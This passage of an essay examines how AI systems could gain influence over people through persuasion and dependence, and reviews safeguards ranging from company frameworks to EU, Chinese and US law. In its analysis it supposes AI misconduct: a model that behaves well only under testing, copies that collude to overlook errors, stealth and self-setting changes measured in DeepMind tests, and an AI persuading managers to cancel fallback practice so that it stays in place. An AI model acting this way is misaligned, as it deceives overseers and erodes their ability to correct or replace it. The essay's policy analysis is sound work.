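Both definitions compare the future people get with the one they could have had. Later generations can overthrow a bad government or learn from its mistakes, but they could do neither if an AI had permanent control. Suppose it let people live in comfort on Earth and used the rest of the reachable universe for something worthless. Everyone alive might be content, yet humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential. Yudkowsky and Soares call such an outcome "a waste of a universe".

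Neither definition treats self-government as valuable in itself. If an AI that nobody could remove used its power to create a wonderful future, it would not have destroyed much potential. Such cases are hard to classify in advance. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether a definition should refer to lost potential or lost expected value. Suppose an AI takes permanent control and is equally likely to rule well or terribly. A good future is still possible, so the potential may remain, but the expected value of the future could have fallen sharply.

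### Welfare against self-government

Someone who puts welfare first might answer that most people have never had any real say in the direction of civilisation. A nurse who kept her health, her family and her daily freedoms under an AI might not notice any loss. If the AI also cured diseases and prevented wars, she would be better off. Bales's categories allow for this, because people could lose their influence over civilisation while keeping the power to build good lives. Bales also notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

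This view fits the priorities many people seem to have. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares guessed that people would change their minds if they thought about it more. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus* makes the related point that most ethical views prioritize preventing extinction, while the importance of other losses of potential is more open to dispute.

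But concern for welfare does not always favour accepting AI control. Someone who counts the welfare of future people as much as that of the living might agree with Bostrom and Ord, because a humanity confined to one planet would have far fewer descendants. The answer could change again if AI systems can have good lives of their own, since a universe full of flourishing AI might not be a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord as saying that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*. However, nobody knows whether AI systems can have good lives.

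Others object to AI control even if people live well under it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose account Bales discusses, holds that one party can dominate another just by being able to control them, even if it never does. The nurse would be free to live as she liked only as long as the AI allowed it. Someone who judges AI control by people's welfare could reply that she is no safer under human governments, some of which have nuclear weapons.

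For someone who cares only about welfare, which kind of rule would be safer depends on how reliably the AI cares about people in the right way. People would need to find this out before they gave up control, because they could not correct a mistake afterwards. Even that person therefore has a reason to keep the power to switch an AI off.

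## Whether training, testing and law can limit AI influence

Existing safeguards limit lies and crude manipulation better than they limit dependence or persuasion that uses accurate claims. Companies can train a model to behave better and test it before release, governments can ban certain uses, and institutions can keep the ability to work without AI. Most of these measures cost money or drive away customers, and the company that has to apply them often bears the loss.

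### Training and instructions

The simplest safeguard is an instruction to tell the truth. When Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o this instruction, the share of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories that were clearly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, and the conversations lost more than half their effect. But the instruction doesn't prevent persuasion with accurate claims, and in the large British study AI persuaded people best when it used facts. The instruction is also easy to delete, and sellers with poor products or campaigns with weak cases would gain most from deleting it.

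Developers can also train a model to refuse to manipulate people. This training lasts longer than an instruction but is less precise, because models don't always recognise manipulation. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative tactics even when Akbulut and colleagues told it not to deceive anyone. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

A customer's instructions may be enough to make a model refuse less often. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model cooperated with misuse in 32 per cent of test scenarios when the customer's instructions encouraged it, up from 20 per cent for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the rise to the model's improved ability to follow instructions, which customers pay for.

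Developers can try to reduce flattery by giving users' momentary approval less weight in training. xAI uses a second AI model to judge how serious any bad behaviour is, and lowers the score of replies that contain it. Grok 4.20 went along with users' delusions in 2 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 8 per cent for Grok 4.1. But when xAI compared replies to users with opposite beliefs, the replies differed substantially in 35 per cent of pairs, almost the same share as for the older Grok 4. The training may have reduced obvious flattery without stopping the model from adjusting its answers to what users already think.

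OpenAI has tried to reduce emotional reliance in a similar way. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. In a test using difficult conversations about attachment, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. The test measured only the model's replies, so it doesn't show whether users became less dependent.

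A model can also leave decisions to the user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to end a relationship instead of giving them an answer. If a man asks whether his mother should move into a care home, the AI could set out the costs, ask him what she wants and suggest that he talk to his sister. The AI would still influence him through what it mentioned, but he would have to do some of the reasoning himself.

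The fractions trial offers some indirect evidence for this approach, since people who had asked AI for hints later did well without it. The main obstacle is that many people want an answer or, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, prefer flattery, and they can get either from a rival chatbot. A company that depends on subscriptions or advertising therefore has a reason to make its AI challenge users less than would be good for them.

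Training offers the least assurance against a misaligned AI that behaves well only during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly tell tests apart from real use.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

When Google DeepMind (2025) revised its safety framework that September, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe additional harm as a reasonably likely result. The company calls this threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. It works as follows:

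1. Before releasing a new leading model, the company runs "early warning" tests.
2. It compares the results with an alert level, set low enough to give warning before a model reaches the threshold itself.
3. If the model reaches the alert level, experts assess how close it is to the threshold and the company plans its response.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards and write a *safety case*, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve this before the public can use the model.

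Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of the model on 610 people in the UK. The test used much the same method as the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, with one-sided cards for comparison.

Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the cards did on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not detectably more effective, and the company concluded that the model was well below the alert level. But a study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement. If one model changed the minds of 30 per cent of people and the next changed 35 per cent, the researchers would probably miss the difference.

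The test also covers only part of what an AI could do. Participants had one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of how an assistant they had trusted for a year would influence them. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, acknowledges that behaviour in these experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them. Google DeepMind plans to study voice, video and AI agents next, and is looking for an ethical way to test influence on deeply held beliefs. It has published its materials so that others can repeat the experiments.

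A larger gap is that Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to manipulate others. The company has a separate threshold for models that might undermine human control by themselves. For Gemini 3 Pro, the tests for that threshold measured whether the model could avoid detection and understand its own situation, for example by noticing and changing a setting that limited its output. The model passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests. An AI could do poorly on both kinds of test and still gain influence by winning over its overseers in conversation.

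In the framework, Google DeepMind also recommends moderately strong security for the weights of a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, which is less than it recommends for some other dangers. It argues that very costly security would not be worthwhile because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. This argument is reasonable for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but less so for gradual changes in belief that nobody notices.

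Competition gives the company another reason to accept risk. When deciding whether to release a model, it may consider whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little danger. Each company could be right about its own release while the total danger grew.

When Axios asked what Google was doing to limit manipulation, a representative said the company was tracking models' ability to manipulate and had developed new tests involving people (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Such tests help only if the company acts on the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about fourteen pages to manipulation, including outside testing. But its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on hacking and weapons, and none on manipulation.

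Companies can also publish their assessments late or less often. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that critics said it had publicly promised. Google later said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family", according to Fortune, although later versions can behave quite differently from the first.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of four dangers that could delay a release, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk in that category. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework now covers only dangers that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. It said it would instead address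 persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

These measures can stop a campaign from openly using ChatGPT to persuade voters. But they work mostly after release, and they don't set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would hold a model back. OpenAI partly filled this gap in October 2025 by adding emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. The addition covers one form of dependence but not persuasion about politics or money.

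OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, because nobody has shown that a chatbot's persuasiveness caused a disaster, and it is hard to say how many points of opinion change would be too many. But a framework that covers only sudden, severe harm tends to leave out a slow loss of control, however large it becomes.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research but none for persuasion. The company relies more on training. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It also tells Claude to treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn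 programming.

This standard covers more than most thresholds do, since it applies to ordinary conversations and dependence as well as deliberate misuse. It is also harder to check, because inspectors can count false claims but can't easily tell whether a user would approve of their own reliance if they thought about it.

xAI does test for manipulation, but with a word game. In the game, called MakeMeSay, one AI tries to get another to say a secret word without saying it first. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of games against a small, older model, while Grok 4 had won 13 per cent. xAI concluded that the new model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. The game is a poor basis for that conclusion, because Grok 4 had done badly at it too, yet it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 21 points when Costello and colleagues tested it on people.

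### European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some kinds of manipulation outright. It covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if all of the following are true:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
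- They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The article also bans AI that causes such harm by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban can apply even if a company didn't intend the harm. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it can even cover manipulative techniques that a system learned in training, which matters for models that learn from users' approval. The ban doesn't cover ordinary persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy, according to the guidelines.

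Suppose a bank's chatbot talks 200,000 customers into keeping £3,000 each in an account that pays one percentage point less interest than a rival's. It says only true things about the bank's safety and service. Each customer loses only £30 a year, but the bank gains £6 million. A regulator would struggle to prove that the chatbot impaired anyone's reasoning or that £30 was significant harm.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce four risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines manipulation more broadly than Article 5, including strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, especially in long conversations where people can't detect the influence.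 Accurate persuasion at scale could therefore count, although it's debatable whether accurate persuasion "distorts" beliefs.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation for European regulators, three months after it dropped persuasion from its own framework. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Each company proposes its own limit for acceptable risk, so it can choose one that its models already meet. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act duties that underlie the Code.

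Under the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The causes it lists, such as deception and power-seeking, mostly concern the model's behaviour. But even if the model is obedient, a tax office can be unable to shut it down because its trained staff have left, and the developer may not know about this.

### Companion chatbots in China and the United States

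China has paid more attention to dependence. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would ban misleading users or using "emotional traps" to get them to make unreasonable decisions. It would also bar companies from designing a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them addicted. Services would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily.

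Regulators can enforce a reminder requirement without proving intent. But the draft rules would cover AI companions, not the office software through which a company might come to depend on AI. They also required training data in line with "core socialist values", so they would limit companies' influence over users much more than the state's.

Twelve US states have laws on companion chatbots. New York requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California requires such reminders, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are children. An early version of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards, which can keep people coming back as gambling machines do. Legislators removed that provision, the one aimed most directly at dependence, before the bill passed.

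All of these rules leave much of the problem uncovered:

| Rule | Accurate persuasion at scale | Dependence that nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Mostly allowed if it is open about its aims | Allowed unless the AI manipulates people or exploits a vulnerability |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies may have to assess it, but they propose their own limits | Not one of the four named risks |
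| China's 2025 draft | Mostly allowed | Reminders for users of human-like services |
| US state laws on companions | Allowed | Reminders in some states, but no limits on use |

Legislators would find it hard to close the first gap by banning accurate persuasion, because the ban could also stop an AI from persuading someone to give up a conspiracy theory or see a doctor. They could instead limit who may use persuasive AI and for what, or require companies to publish how their models answer questions about politics and the companies themselves. The second gap may need rules for the institutions that use AI, since they decide whether to keep an alternative to it.

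### Labels and competing advisers

Labels that identify AI are cheap and popular with legislators, but little evidence shows that they reduce persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. They told some readers that an AI expert had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Over 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but the messages were about equally persuasive in every group. Voters in Lin and colleagues' American experiment also changed their views, even though they knew an AI would try to persuade them.

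Labels are still useful for letting lonely people know they are talking to an AI, and they make it harder for one operator to pose as a thousand citizens. A label might limit persuasion more if it named who was behind the message and what they wanted, because people resisted ChatGPT more when they thought it was politically biased. For example, a bank's chatbot could be required to state that the bank earns more when customers stay. But companies would have an incentive to make such a notice as small and dull as possible, and a misaligned AI would have no reason to disclose its aims.

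A second AI could check what the first one says. The best evidence is from Costello and colleagues' experiments, in which corrections more than reversed the effect of claims already known to be false. The corrections came from another copy of the same model with different instructions, so even a model from the same company can correct errors if asked to. But two copies of a misaligned model might agree to overlook the same things.

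A rival assistant can catch slanted answers only if people consult it. Suppose an assistant gives someone 100 slanted answers, and a rival would notice 80 of them. If the person checks one answer in ten, the rival will catch about eight. A browser that checked every answer automatically could catch all 80, but it might raise so many false alarms that the person ignored it. The company behind a popular assistant could weaken this safeguard by making it awkward to share conversations with rivals, or by paying to be the only assistant on a phone.

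Competing AI advisers are most useful for important decisions that somebody is bound to review. A parliament could require two AI systems from different developers to examine a budget and tell each to find faults in the other's advice. Staff would then investigate the points on which the systems disagreed. This would do little to stop the systems from using accurate claims to steer parliament towards a policy they both favoured. It would also do little about dependence, since parliament would now rely on two AI systems.

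### Retained skill and practice without AI

To guard against dependence, people have to stay able to do essential work themselves. In 2013 the US aviation regulator, worried about mistakes in manual flying, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Doctors, accountants and tax officials could likewise handle some cases without AI. They could also give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which would keep them practising while patients and clients still benefited from the AI's advice.

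Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to test, at least once a year, their plans for keeping essential services running. They must also have a plan for leaving any technology company that supports those services. These duties can cover AI that a bank buys from outside. But a bank can meet them by planning to switch to another AI company, so the law protects it from dependence on one supplier more than from dependence on AI.

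Fallback plans cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an insurer saves £10 million a year by using AI to decide claims, and spends £1 million of that on 20 people who decide a sample of claims by hand. A rival that dismisses its last claims staff can charge less. Managers will want to cut a few of these staff each year, and each cut will look sensible. If a regulator requires every insurer to keep such staff, no insurer in that country can undercut the others by dismissing them, though foreign insurers could still undercut them all.

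No experiment has shown how much practice an organisation needs to survive months without AI. The aviation and banking rules suggest governments can impose such practice, but those industries have frequent inspections and long experience of accidents. A small town or charity might need help from a shared reserve of trained staff, as fire brigades help neighbouring towns.

A fallback also works only if people are willing to use it. An AI trying to stay in place could persuade managers, perhaps with accurate figures, that the yearly practice wastes money. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting the schedule in advance and having outside inspectors run the practice, so that the managers the AI advises cannot cancel it.
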